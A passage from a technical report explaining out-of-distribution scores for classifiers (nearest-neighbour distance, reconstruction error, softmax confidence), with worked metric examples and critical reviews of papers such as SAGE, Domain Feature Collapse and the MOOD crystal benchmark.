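# Scoring how far new inputs lie from a model's training data: nearest-neighbour distance, reconstruction error and ensembles

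## What the scores are for, and the terms they need

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then assigns each input one label from a fixed list, which has no entry for "none of these". For example, a neural network trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, has ten outputs, one per digit, and returns a digit even for a photograph of a shoe. An out-of-distribution score is a number computed for a single input and meant to show how unlike the training data that input is. A user can use it to decide whether to rely on the network's answer.

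The network's own probabilities might seem to do this job already. The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one for any image. The largest, the maximum softmax probability, is usually called the confidence. A modest gap between logits is enough to make it high. If one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the confidence is already 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to an MNIST classifier and found an average confidence of 91%. The average was 92% on images of typeface letters, for which no digit label can be right, but only 86% on the real digits that the network misclassified.

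### From an input to a decision

For each new input $x$, a scoring function computes $s(x)$, and the system compares this score with a threshold $\lambda$ chosen beforehand. If high scores mean that the input is dissimilar to the training data, the network predicts when $s(x) < \lambda$, and the system withholds the prediction otherwise. Some scores instead use low values for dissimilar inputs, and a reader who misses this will misinterpret the results.

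What happens to a withheld input depends on the application. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pass it to a human. That suits a chest X-ray better than a car in traffic. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add the option of a safe fallback, which the system can carry out without waiting for a person. Papers use different terms for withholding a prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses "abstain" for any prediction that a threshold blocks. *GLiDE* (2026) calls that "deferral" and reserves "abstention" for a model that has learned "I don't know" as an additional label. By *GLiDE*'s definition, an out-of-distribution score produces deferrals, since it doesn't change the classifier's labels.

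### What counts as out-of-distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution $P(x, y)$ from which the training inputs $x$ and their labels $y$ come. We observe only a sample from it, the training set. An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. These terms describe an image's source, and the same image could in principle come from either source, which limits what a score of a single image can establish. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with a stricter definition. They require that nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution fall in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Pictures of cars meet this condition when the training set consists of labelled animal pictures. Slightly blurred digits presumably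 don't meet it when the training set is MNIST, because some MNIST digits are already a little blurred.

Two kinds of shift matter most. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the rule that connects inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Pedestrians look darker at night, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane and has no correct label to choose.

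Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of shift count as OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve the term for new classes, while others include changes of style and context. Zhang and colleagues use the narrower definition and count a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses the wider one and counts even dog breeds missing from the training data as OOD. (Hodge and colleagues also use "semantic shift" for labels whose meaning changes over time.) The definition affects how a detector is evaluated, since flagging the blurry dog is a false alarm under the narrower definition and a success under the wider one. A score meant to register blur, noise and other corruptions makes sense only under the wider definition.

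OOD inputs also differ in difficulty, and are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. In a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around MNIST, digits from two other collections, SVHN and USPS, serve as covariate shift. Letters and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, which share MNIST's plain background, serve as near OOD, and textures, objects and scenes serve as far OOD. The boundary is partly subjective, and Valdenegro-Toro lists Fashion-MNIST as far. For ImageNet, a photograph collection of 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to sort the OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes "near" mean little more than "hard".

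### Three signals

Images are awkward to compare by their pixels, so most methods compress them first. An encoder is a network that maps an input to a shorter vector, called its embedding, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. A decoder maps an embedding back to the input's original format. An autoencoder combines an encoder and a decoder, and is trained to reproduce its inputs. A supervised autoencoder learns to predict the label from the embedding at the same time.

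Such a model offers three signals about a new input. The kNN distance (for *k* nearest neighbours) measures how far the input's embedding is from the nearest training embeddings. The reconstruction error measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the input, as the mean squared difference between the input and its copy. Using this error assumes that a model trained only on normal inputs will copy new normal inputs well and abnormal ones poorly, an assumption that Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) both state and doubt in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The output probabilities indicate how uncertain the prediction is. None of the three quite measures whether the input came from another distribution, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this gap in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

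In most of machine learning, an ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, with their outputs averaged or compared. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson, 2025) also uses "ensemble" for the score that its method, SAGE, produces by merging the three signals above. That score comes from a single supervised autoencoder. The paper mentions ensembles in the usual sense too, and objects to the resources needed to train several networks. This report calls a set of networks a "network ensemble" and the merged score a "combined score".

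### Measuring a detector on ten inputs

Suppose that a detector scores five in-distribution and five OOD inputs, and that high means dissimilar.

| Input type | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 |
| OOD | 25, 60, 80, 90, 100 |

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random OOD input is scored as less similar to the training data than a random in-distribution input. The five OOD and five in-distribution inputs form 25 pairs. The OOD input scoring 25 exceeds two in-distribution scores, the one scoring 60 exceeds four, and the other three exceed all five. So 21 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and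 perfect separation gives 1.

A working system needs a threshold, but the AUROC is computed without choosing one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs here, the threshold must accept all of them to reach 95%, so it sits just above 70. The OOD inputs scoring 25 and 60 also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. One unusual in-distribution input can largely determine FPR95. If the input scoring 70 had scored 50, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.88.

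FPR95 depends on which group counts as positive. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treat in-distribution inputs as positive, which matches the reading just given. Zhang and colleagues, in version 1.5, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags while it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching every OOD input means flagging everything from 25 upwards, including three of the five in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

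Coverage is the share of all inputs that pass the filter and receive a prediction. A threshold of 75 lets seven of the ten through, for a coverage of 70%, and a threshold of 50 lets five through. Unlike the AUROC, coverage and the reviewer's workload depend on the mixture of inputs. If the same detector, with its threshold at 50, receives 1,000 inputs of which ten are OOD, it catches eight of the ten but also rejects a fifth of the 990 ordinary inputs. The reviewer then receives 206 cases, of which 198 are false alarms, even though the AUROC is still 0.84.

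### The softmax baseline

Salehi and colleagues trace the interest in odd observations to a 1969 definition of an outlier. For neural networks, the usual starting point is the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They showed that confidence is misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking, because OOD inputs tend to get somewhat less of it than correctly classified ones. Their baseline uses the maximum softmax probability as a score, and a low score means the input is dissimilar to the training data. For the MNIST classifier, it separated digits from uniform random noise with an AUROC of 0.99 and from typeface letters with an AUROC of 0.85. It did much worse for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, where the AUROC was only 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are close to newspaper prose.

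The other two signals already appear in the same paper. It attaches a decoder to the classifier, uses the reconstruction to help detect abnormal inputs, and suggests distance to other examples of the predicted class as future work. Many detectors have followed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 of them on 56 ImageNet models that shared one architecture but were trained differently, and found no detector that was best for all the models. Li and colleagues still rate the old baseline as highly competitive.

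### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and detecting inputs the model will misclassify as separate problems. Research then split along similar lines. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes misclassification detection, OOD detection and selective classification (predicting only on some inputs) as separate fields, and benchmarks their methods against each other.

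A model can do well on OOD inputs and still make errors on in-distribution ones. In a speech experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a network had to name the speech sound in a short slice of audio. Its error rate was only slightly higher on distorted recordings (30.43%) than on clean ones (29.69%). The distorted recordings were OOD, and the detector with the decoder picked them out easily. Its AUROC, averaged over eight kinds of background noise and a set of Chinese speech, was 0.97, against 0.80 for softmax confidence. Anyone who used that detector to prevent errors would have discarded a great deal of audio for almost no gain in accuracy. Conversely, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training data, which is clearly in-distribution.

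Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards. Its target is the inputs on which the model fails, which they call "out-of-model-scope". Their experiments show that the monitor that ranks highest at OOD detection may not be the best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) agrees, calling OOD detection a rough proxy for model errors at best.

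Selective risk is the suitable measure for error. It is the share of wrong answers among the predictions that the system lets through. In the ten-input example, if the OOD inputs are blurred digits, the classifier might misread the in-distribution digit that scores 30 and the blurred ones that score 90 and 100, and get the rest right. With no filter, it is wrong three times in ten. A threshold of 75 leaves one error in seven predictions, about 14%. Tightening the threshold to 50 removes two more inputs, both read correctly, and raises the risk to 20%. A stricter filter usually lowers the risk, but only to the extent that inputs with higher scores are more likely to be misread.

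Another use is to predict a model's accuracy on a whole new dataset, such as images from another hospital, before anyone has labelled it. This requires only one estimate for the whole dataset, so a method may correctly predict 80% accuracy without identifying which fifth of the answers is wrong. One method learns a confidence threshold and takes the share of new inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten accuracy-prediction methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most did well on synthetic corruptions, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location or of the people in the photographs. Earlier studies had relied mostly on synthetic shifts.

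## Choosing and training the latent space

Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two images look alike. Suppose a black image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because 20 turn black and 20 turn white. Deleting the line changes only 20, so by pixel distance a blank image is closer to the original than the shifted line is. An encoder that has learned to read digits should place the two lines close together and the blank image farther away, since moving a stroke by one pixel rarely changes the digit. The argument for measuring distances between embeddings rests largely on examples like this one, and Schreyer and colleagues don't test SAGE's latent distances against pixel distances.

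However, an encoder $f$ can discard differences between inputs. If two inputs have the same embedding, so that $f(x) = f(x')$, then any score computed from the embedding alone is the same for both, whatever its formula. Reconstruction error is a partial exception, because it compares the decoder's copy with the original input.

### Feature collapse

A classifier's training loss depends only on how well it predicts the labels, so training does little to make the encoder keep features that don't help with prediction. Discarding these features is known as feature collapse. For example, if a network is trained to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, the features that mark an image as an X-ray don't help it tell one disease from another, because every training image has them. But those features would be the easiest way to recognise that a photograph of a street sign is unlike the training data.

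Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. They divide an input $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label within the training data, and domain features $x_d$, which mark what kind of image it is, and they assume that the two are statistically independent. Their idealised encoder produces the embedding $z$ that minimises

$$L = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

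Here $I(a; b)$ is the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises the embedding for everything it retains about the input, the second rewards it for what it retains about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Because the two kinds of feature are independent,

$$I(x; z) \ge I(x_d; z) + I(x_y; z)$$

When all the training data come from one domain, $x_d$ doesn't help to predict $y$. Keeping information about $x_d$ in the embedding therefore raises the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best embedding has $I(x_d; z) = 0$ and is useless for recognising other domains.

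Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on $I(x; z)$, so the theorem describes a limit that real networks may only approach. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they didn't measure the mutual information directly in their experiments. A detector might do badly because the embedding lacks the information or because the detector uses it poorly.

Their experiments used 11 datasets that each cover one domain, such as satellite images, colon tissue or playing cards. In each of five runs, they withheld a random third of the classes from training and used these as OOD inputs from the same domain. Digits, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and other images served as OOD inputs from other domains. The table gives average AUROCs for kNN distance in several latent spaces, leaving out a rock dataset that the summary results exclude as an outlier. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image encoder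 trained on varied unlabelled images, and ResNet50 is a standard image network.

| Features | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the task | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| ResNet50, fine-tuned on the task | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| ResNet50, trained from scratch to group images by class | 0.780 | 0.878 |
| Unchanged DINOv2 as a first filter, then fine-tuned ResNet50 | 0.758 | 0.992 |

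The first two rows show the same encoder before and after fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes and worsened detection of new domains, as the theory predicts. But an AUROC of 0.91 is still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the collapse is only partial.

The paper's abstract overstates one result, giving an FPR95 of 53% for telling MNIST digits from medical images. In the detailed results for colon tissue, the figure for MNIST is 38%, and 53% is the average for softmax confidence over all eight outside datasets. Even 38% is poor for such an easy task, since kNN distance in the unchanged DINOv2 space had an FPR95 of 0.0% on it.

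### Three sources of embeddings

The latent space that takes the least compute to obtain is the task model's own, usually the output of its penultimate layer (the one just before the output layer). It needs no extra training, and distance is then measured in the same representation that produces the prediction. The drawback is feature collapse, and some models have no suitable layer. For example, one of the predictors that Schreyer and colleagues filter is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and computes no embedding.

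By contrast, a large pretrained encoder is trained to represent many kinds of image, so it retains features that a narrow task would discard, but it may not separate the classes that matter to the user. In the table, unchanged DINOv2 features were nearly perfect at rejecting other domains but weak at detecting unseen classes from the same domain. The pretraining data may also have included images like the supposed OOD inputs, which would inflate the encoder's measured performance. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays partly to address this, assuming that DINOv2 had not been trained on similar images, and its features still separated them from colon tissue almost perfectly.

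The last row of the table combines the two spaces. Yang and colleagues first reject any input whose kNN distance in the DINOv2 space exceeds that of 99% of the training images, then score the rest in the fine-tuned network's space. This kept nearly all of the advantages of both spaces. It worked badly on the rock dataset, where a few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, made the threshold much too high. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 98% reduced FPR95 for other domains from 52.5% to 27.9%.

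The third source is a separate supervised autoencoder, as in SAGE. It can accompany any predictor, including a random forest, and training it to reconstruct its inputs encourages the encoder to keep features that the labels don't require. In the dissertation *Enhancing Generalization of Machine Learning Models for Oncology Informatics*, Schreyer (2025) gives two reasons for this choice. The latent space is interpretable and separates the classes, and training takes less computation than for larger alternatives such as the variational autoencoder, which represents each input by a probability distribution. The original models ran on a laptop. However, the distances and the predictions come from different models, so an input that is ordinary for the autoencoder can still be unusual for the predictor. Schreyer also acknowledges that SAGE was not compared with leading rival methods, so the dissertation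 doesn't show whether this latent space is better than the other two.

### Training the supervised autoencoder

SAGE trains its encoder and decoder together with a small task network, the part that predicts the label, on the sum of two losses. For a classifier, the loss on one input is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 - \log p_y$$

The first term is the reconstruction error between the input $x$ and the decoder's copy $\hat{x}$, averaged over their $n$ values. The second is the cross-entropy, where $p_y$ is the probability that the task network assigns to the correct label. When the target is a number, a squared prediction error replaces the second term.

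SAGE adds the two terms without weights, which is still a choice about their relative importance. If the task network gives the correct digit a probability of 98%, the cross-entropy is only 0.02. Once most digits are at that level, further training probably improves the copies more than the predicted labels.

Schreyer and colleagues compressed the 784 pixel values of each MNIST image into two dimensions, which they could plot directly. The task network reached an F1 score of 97.9% on test digits using only these two numbers (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that are found). For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, they tried several sizes and chose 16 dimensions because the training loss stopped falling at that point. They used a single dimension for UCI Abalone, which records eight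 features, such as length and shell weight, for each of 4,177 shellfish. The task there is to predict the number of rings in the shell.

CIFAR-10 needed a more elaborate procedure. The encoder was a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, already trained on ImageNet. During the first ten passes through the data, Schreyer and colleagues trained only the encoder and the task network, and they added a centre loss, which pulls each embedding $z$ towards a centre $c_y$ for its class. In its usual form, up to a constant factor, this makes the loss

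$$L_1 = -\log p_y + 0.1\,\lVert z - c_y \rVert^2$$

They also pushed the centres of different classes apart. The next ten passes trained the decoder as well, with learning rates low enough to preserve the layout from the first stage. Because the encoder had organised its latent space around the classes before reconstruction had any influence, the decoder may protect less against feature collapse.

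### Does centre loss harm detection?

Centre loss may remove some of the information a score needs to detect corruptions. If the loss reached zero, every image in a class would have the same embedding, so the embedding would retain nothing about differences in blur, lighting or style within the class.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026), Ray reported that centre loss makes OOD detection worse. Ray trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on three OOD sets: photographs of street numbers (SVHN), 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. A small network combined the distance to the nearest class mean, the cosine similarity to the class means and the uncertainty of the prediction. Ray trained this network on SVHN images and noise, though the SVHN test images were different.

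| Training | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.40% | 0.9163 | 0.8955 | 0.9980 | 0.9366 |
| Without centre loss | 93.11% | 0.9372 | 0.9079 | 1.0000 | 0.9483 |

Removing centre loss helped on all three sets, but the average gain is only 0.0117 and comes from one random seed. Ray repeated the version with centre loss on five seeds, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a mean of 0.9337 and a standard deviation of 0.0085. The single run without centre loss exceeds the best of these by just 0.0035. Because that version was not repeated, the harm from centre loss is plausible but unproven. According to the paper's discussion, leaving SVHN out of the combining network's training cut the SVHN AUROC to 0.8914, but in the paper's results it rose slightly to 0.9222. The 0.8914 figure is for CIFAR-100.

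Ray suggests two ways that very tight clusters could harm OOD detection. They may compress the space between classes, where OOD inputs could otherwise stand out, and they may make the covariance matrix used in Ray's distance numerically unstable. Neither applies straightforwardly to SAGE, because Schreyer and colleagues push the class centres apart, which works against the compression, and use a kNN distance, which needs no covariance matrix. However, they give centre loss a weight of 0.1, ten times Ray's.

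Schreyer and colleagues report that their first training stage separated the classes better, and Ray reports that OOD detection got slightly worse. Both could be true of the same network, because they measured different things. Settling the matter for SAGE would take several training runs with and without centre loss, scored by kNN distance on the same corruptions.

### Layer, dimension and scale

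Anyone who takes embeddings from an existing network also has to pick a layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) compared layers in seven families of vision models. Each layer's score was the largest class probability that the network's final stage produced from that layer's features. The last layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging the scores of a few layers helped some models, above all CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With ImageNet as the training distribution, the paper's method of selecting layers reduced one CLIP model's average FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0%. It also reduced another CLIP model's average, but raised that model's FPR95 on a set of scene photographs from 37.4% to 45.6%. The best combination of layers differed between training datasets. These results concern confidence scores, so they are only indirect evidence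 about distances.

Ray's experiments are more directly relevant to distances. Joining an early layer to the last one gave an average AUROC of 0.9366, against 0.9270 for the last layer alone. The difference is about the size of the variation between seeds. It came mostly from SVHN, where adding the early layer raised the AUROC from 0.8988 to 0.9163, while CIFAR-100 hardly changed. This fits the usual account, in which early layers represent texture and colour and late layers represent the kind of object. An earlier layer is therefore worth trying for blur and noise.

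More dimensions leave room for more features, but some will carry mostly noise, which adds to every distance. Schreyer and colleagues chose 16 dimensions for CIFAR-10 by training loss, which indicates how many are useful for copying and labelling training images, but not how many are useful for detecting a shift. The single dimension for Abalone is a severe restriction, since shellfish with very different measurements must share the same position on a line. The dimension can also be reduced after training, as Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) do in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* for networks that outline structures in medical images.

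Ordinary distance gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most. Suppose the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. A new embedding 5 units from the mean is unremarkable if it is displaced along the first axis and extreme if it is displaced along the second, yet the ordinary distance is 5 in both cases. Whitening rescales the space so that the training embeddings vary equally in all directions, which changes the two distances to 0.5 and 5. Measuring distance from a mean after whitening is equivalent to using the Mahalanobis distance, which Ray uses. However, whitening also magnifies directions in which the embeddings barely vary, and that small variation may be meaningless.

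L2 normalisation instead divides each embedding by its length, so that only direction counts. Ray adopted it after finding that one direction accounted for 54.9% of the variance in early experiments, but never tested the method without it. The same paper's baselines give a reason not to whiten by default. On an ordinary classifier's features, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.679, while a nearest-neighbour distance based on direction reached 0.897. Normalising makes little sense in latent spaces with very few dimensions. In SAGE's two dimensions for MNIST it would leave only an angle, and in its single dimension for Abalone only the sign.

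### When no distance works: the MOOD benchmark

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, whose embeddings tend to form one cluster per class. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) instead examined graph neural networks that predict numerical values for physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness. These networks represent a crystal as a graph of atoms and the links between them. Researchers searching for new materials look for unfamiliar crystals, so a warning about unreliable predictions would be valuable.

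The benchmark covers five properties, four network designs and 15 rules for dividing the crystals. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a crystal contains oxygen, and nine concern structure, such as whether it is cubic. For each rule, the larger group supplied the training data and the smaller group supplied the OOD data. Yu and colleagues dropped rules that put fewer than 50 crystals in the smaller group, leaving 264 settings. They trained the networks with three random seeds and applied 15 detectors to the penultimate layer, including kNN distance, Mahalanobis distance and several estimates of the density of the training embeddings.

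None of the detectors worked well. Their mean AUROCs ranged from 0.496 to 0.531, and every median was within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best detector, which Yu and colleagues call Cosine, scores an input by the angle between its embedding and the closest training embedding. Its AUROC exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate embeddings labelled as in-distribution or OOD. A probe's performance indicates whether the embeddings contain a usable signal. The probe can't serve as a detector because it needs labelled examples of OOD inputs, which a detector should catch without such examples. Li and colleagues use oracle detectors for a similar purpose. If the probe's AUROC is below 0.55, Yu and colleagues diagnose an encoder bottleneck, meaning that the embedding contains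 no signal the probe can use. If the probe reaches 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05, they diagnose a method bottleneck, meaning that the signal is present but the detectors fail to use it. If the probe reaches 0.55 without that lead, they call the task "mixed".

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average detector | Cosine | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
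| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The method bottleneck depends on which detector the probe is compared with. Yu and colleagues point out that the probe leads Cosine by only 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus, so both tasks would count as mixed if the probe were compared with the best detector. The averages for these two tasks also obscure sharp differences between settings. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the labels to see what a probe could achieve by chance, the real probe did significantly better in only 27% to 29% of settings. Its AUROC was close to 1 in some of those, but in most of the remaining settings there was apparently little for a better detector to find.

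The encoder bottleneck doesn't depend on the choice of detector, and using a small neural network as a more flexible probe gave much the same results. Yu and colleagues explain the bottleneck by what each task requires. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so a network must represent them to predict it. Bulk modulus, the resistance to uniform compression, depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well while discarding other information. They checked this with a description of each crystal's composition that involves no neural network. On the three encoder-bottlenecked tasks, the probe stayed close to chance even when the two groups of crystals differed greatly in composition. The embedding had lost a difference that was present in the input, a case of feature collapse in a model that predicts numbers.

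Some of the supposed shifts may not be real. The formation-energy dataset contains only perovskites, a single family of crystals, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of its OOD groups resemble the training data. A more worrying problem is an inconsistency in their appendix. The rules for "cubic" and "high symmetry" crystals both select those with a symmetry number of 195 or more, so they should produce the same division. Yet for shear modulus, one network's OOD error is 75% above its in-distribution error under the first rule and slightly below it under the second. Presumably at least one of the divisions differs from its description. The near-chance results don't depend on these rules alone, though, because kNN and Mahalanobis distance also stayed within about 0.05 of guessing under three other ways of dividing the refractive index and shear modulus data.

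The detectors did better where the shift increased the network's error more. In 153 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was higher on the OOD crystals. For each detector, Yu and colleagues fitted a line to those 153 settings, relating AUROC to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of OOD error to in-distribution error. For Cosine the slope was 0.60, so a doubling of the error ratio corresponded to a rise of about 0.18 in AUROC, and the fit explained 45% of the variation. Over all 264 settings it explained 27%. Users can't rely on this relationship to predict whether a detector will work, because computing the error ratio requires the correct answers for OOD inputs.

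A further test measured how well withholding the predictions with the most suspicious scores removed large errors. A score of 0 means no better than withholding at random, and 1 means always withholding the worst predictions first. The eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, with kNN distance at 0.36, though for only one training seed. So a distance that barely separates OOD crystals from ordinary ones can still be of some use for avoiding errors.

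Distances commonly reach AUROCs above 0.85 on images, and MOOD doesn't show that they fail there. It also doesn't test encoders trained with a decoder. Yu and colleagues recommend adding training objectives that preserve information the task doesn't need, and reconstruction is one candidate.

### A check before trusting a distance

The probe takes little enough compute to use on any encoder. It needs examples of a few shifts that the system is likely to meet, such as blur, a new camera or a class left out of training, and an equal number of ordinary inputs that the encoder never trained on. The probe is a logistic regression trained to separate the embeddings of the two groups. Its AUROC on held-out examples can then be compared with the AUROC of the intended distance on the same inputs. If the shifted inputs are altered copies of ordinary ones, each copy and its original should both go in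 the probe's training data or both in its test data.

If the probe does well and the distance doesn't, a different scaling, layer or distance may recover the signal. If both score near 0.5, the next step is to train a classifier on the raw inputs. If that classifier succeeds, the encoder has lost the information, and the remedy is another layer, a pretrained encoder or a training loss that preserves more of the input.

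A linear probe can miss a signal that a distance score would catch. If ordinary embeddings form a ball and the shifted ones surround it on all sides, no linear boundary separates them, but the shifted ones are all farther from the training data. Using a small neural network as a second probe guards against this. Each type of shift also needs its own result, because pooling can hide a failure on blur behind a strong result on noise.

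## Scoring by distance to the nearest training points

Once an encoder has passed such a check, the kNN distance needs no further training. It needs a stored copy of the training embeddings, known as the reference set, and a search through that set for each new input. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set out the usual version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*:

1. Run all $n$ training inputs through the encoder and take the embeddings from the penultimate layer.
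2. Divide each embedding by its length and store the results, $z_1, \dots, z_n$.
3. Embed the new input in the same way, which gives $z$.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every stored embedding and sort the distances, so that $r_1(z) \le r_2(z) \le \dots \le r_n(z)$.
5. Use the $k$-th distance, $r_k(z)$, as the score.

A high score means the input is dissimilar to the training data. Sun and colleagues negate the score, so in their paper a low score means dissimilar. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, which requires no out-of-distribution examples.

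SAGE skips the normalisation in step 2 and replaces the $k$-th distance with the mean of the first $k$:

$$\bar r_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j(z)$$

Schreyer and colleagues set $k$ to 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 20 for Abalone. The choice between the two formulas seems to matter little, because Sun and colleagues found that both did about equally well on ImageNet when each used its own best $k$.

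Normalisation mattered far more. Without it, the FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 38% to about 99%. If two embeddings point 10 degrees apart, the distance between them is 0.17 when both have length 1 and 1.74 when both have length 10. In-distribution images had the longer embeddings in this network, so they were far from one another even when they pointed in nearly the same direction. After normalisation, the distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, because $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$.

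### A worked example

Suppose the reference set contains five embeddings in two dimensions. Four form a cluster at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The fifth, at (4.5, 4), is an outlier, perhaps a badly smudged digit. A new input P is at (4, 4), next to the outlier, and another, Q, is at (2, 1), just outside the cluster.

The distances from P to the training points, in order, are 0.50, 4.24, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.66. From Q they are 1.00, 1.41, 2.00, 2.24 and 3.91.

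| New input | Nearest distance ($k=1$) | Third distance ($k=3$) | Mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, beside the outlier | 0.50 | 5.00 | 3.25 |
| Q, beside the cluster | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.47 |

With $k=1$, P appears more similar to the training data than Q, because a single outlying training image is enough to give any input near it a low score. With $k=3$, the order reverses. The mean of the three distances gives the same order as the third distance, though the short distance to the outlier lowers P's score somewhat.

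The same choice matters when the score is used to find outliers within the training set. A training point is at distance zero from itself, so with $k=1$ every training point scores zero unless the search leaves that point out. With the point left out, the outlier's distance to its third-nearest neighbour is 5.41. Schreyer and colleagues also score their training images and don't mention leaving each image out of its own search, but one zero among 100 distances lowers the mean by only one or two per cent.

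### What the distance says about density

The distance also gives an estimate of how densely the training embeddings fill the space around the new one. A ball centred on $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ training points. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\, V_k(z)} = \frac{k}{n\, c_d\, r_k(z)^d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the example with $k=3$, the estimate is $3/(5\pi \cdot 2^2) \approx 0.048$ at Q and $3/(5\pi \cdot 5^2) \approx 0.008$ at P. For fixed $k$ and $n$, a longer distance always means a lower density, so the two put inputs in the same order.

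Sun and colleagues use this link to justify the threshold. If a share $\varepsilon$ of incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with embedding $z$ is in-distribution:

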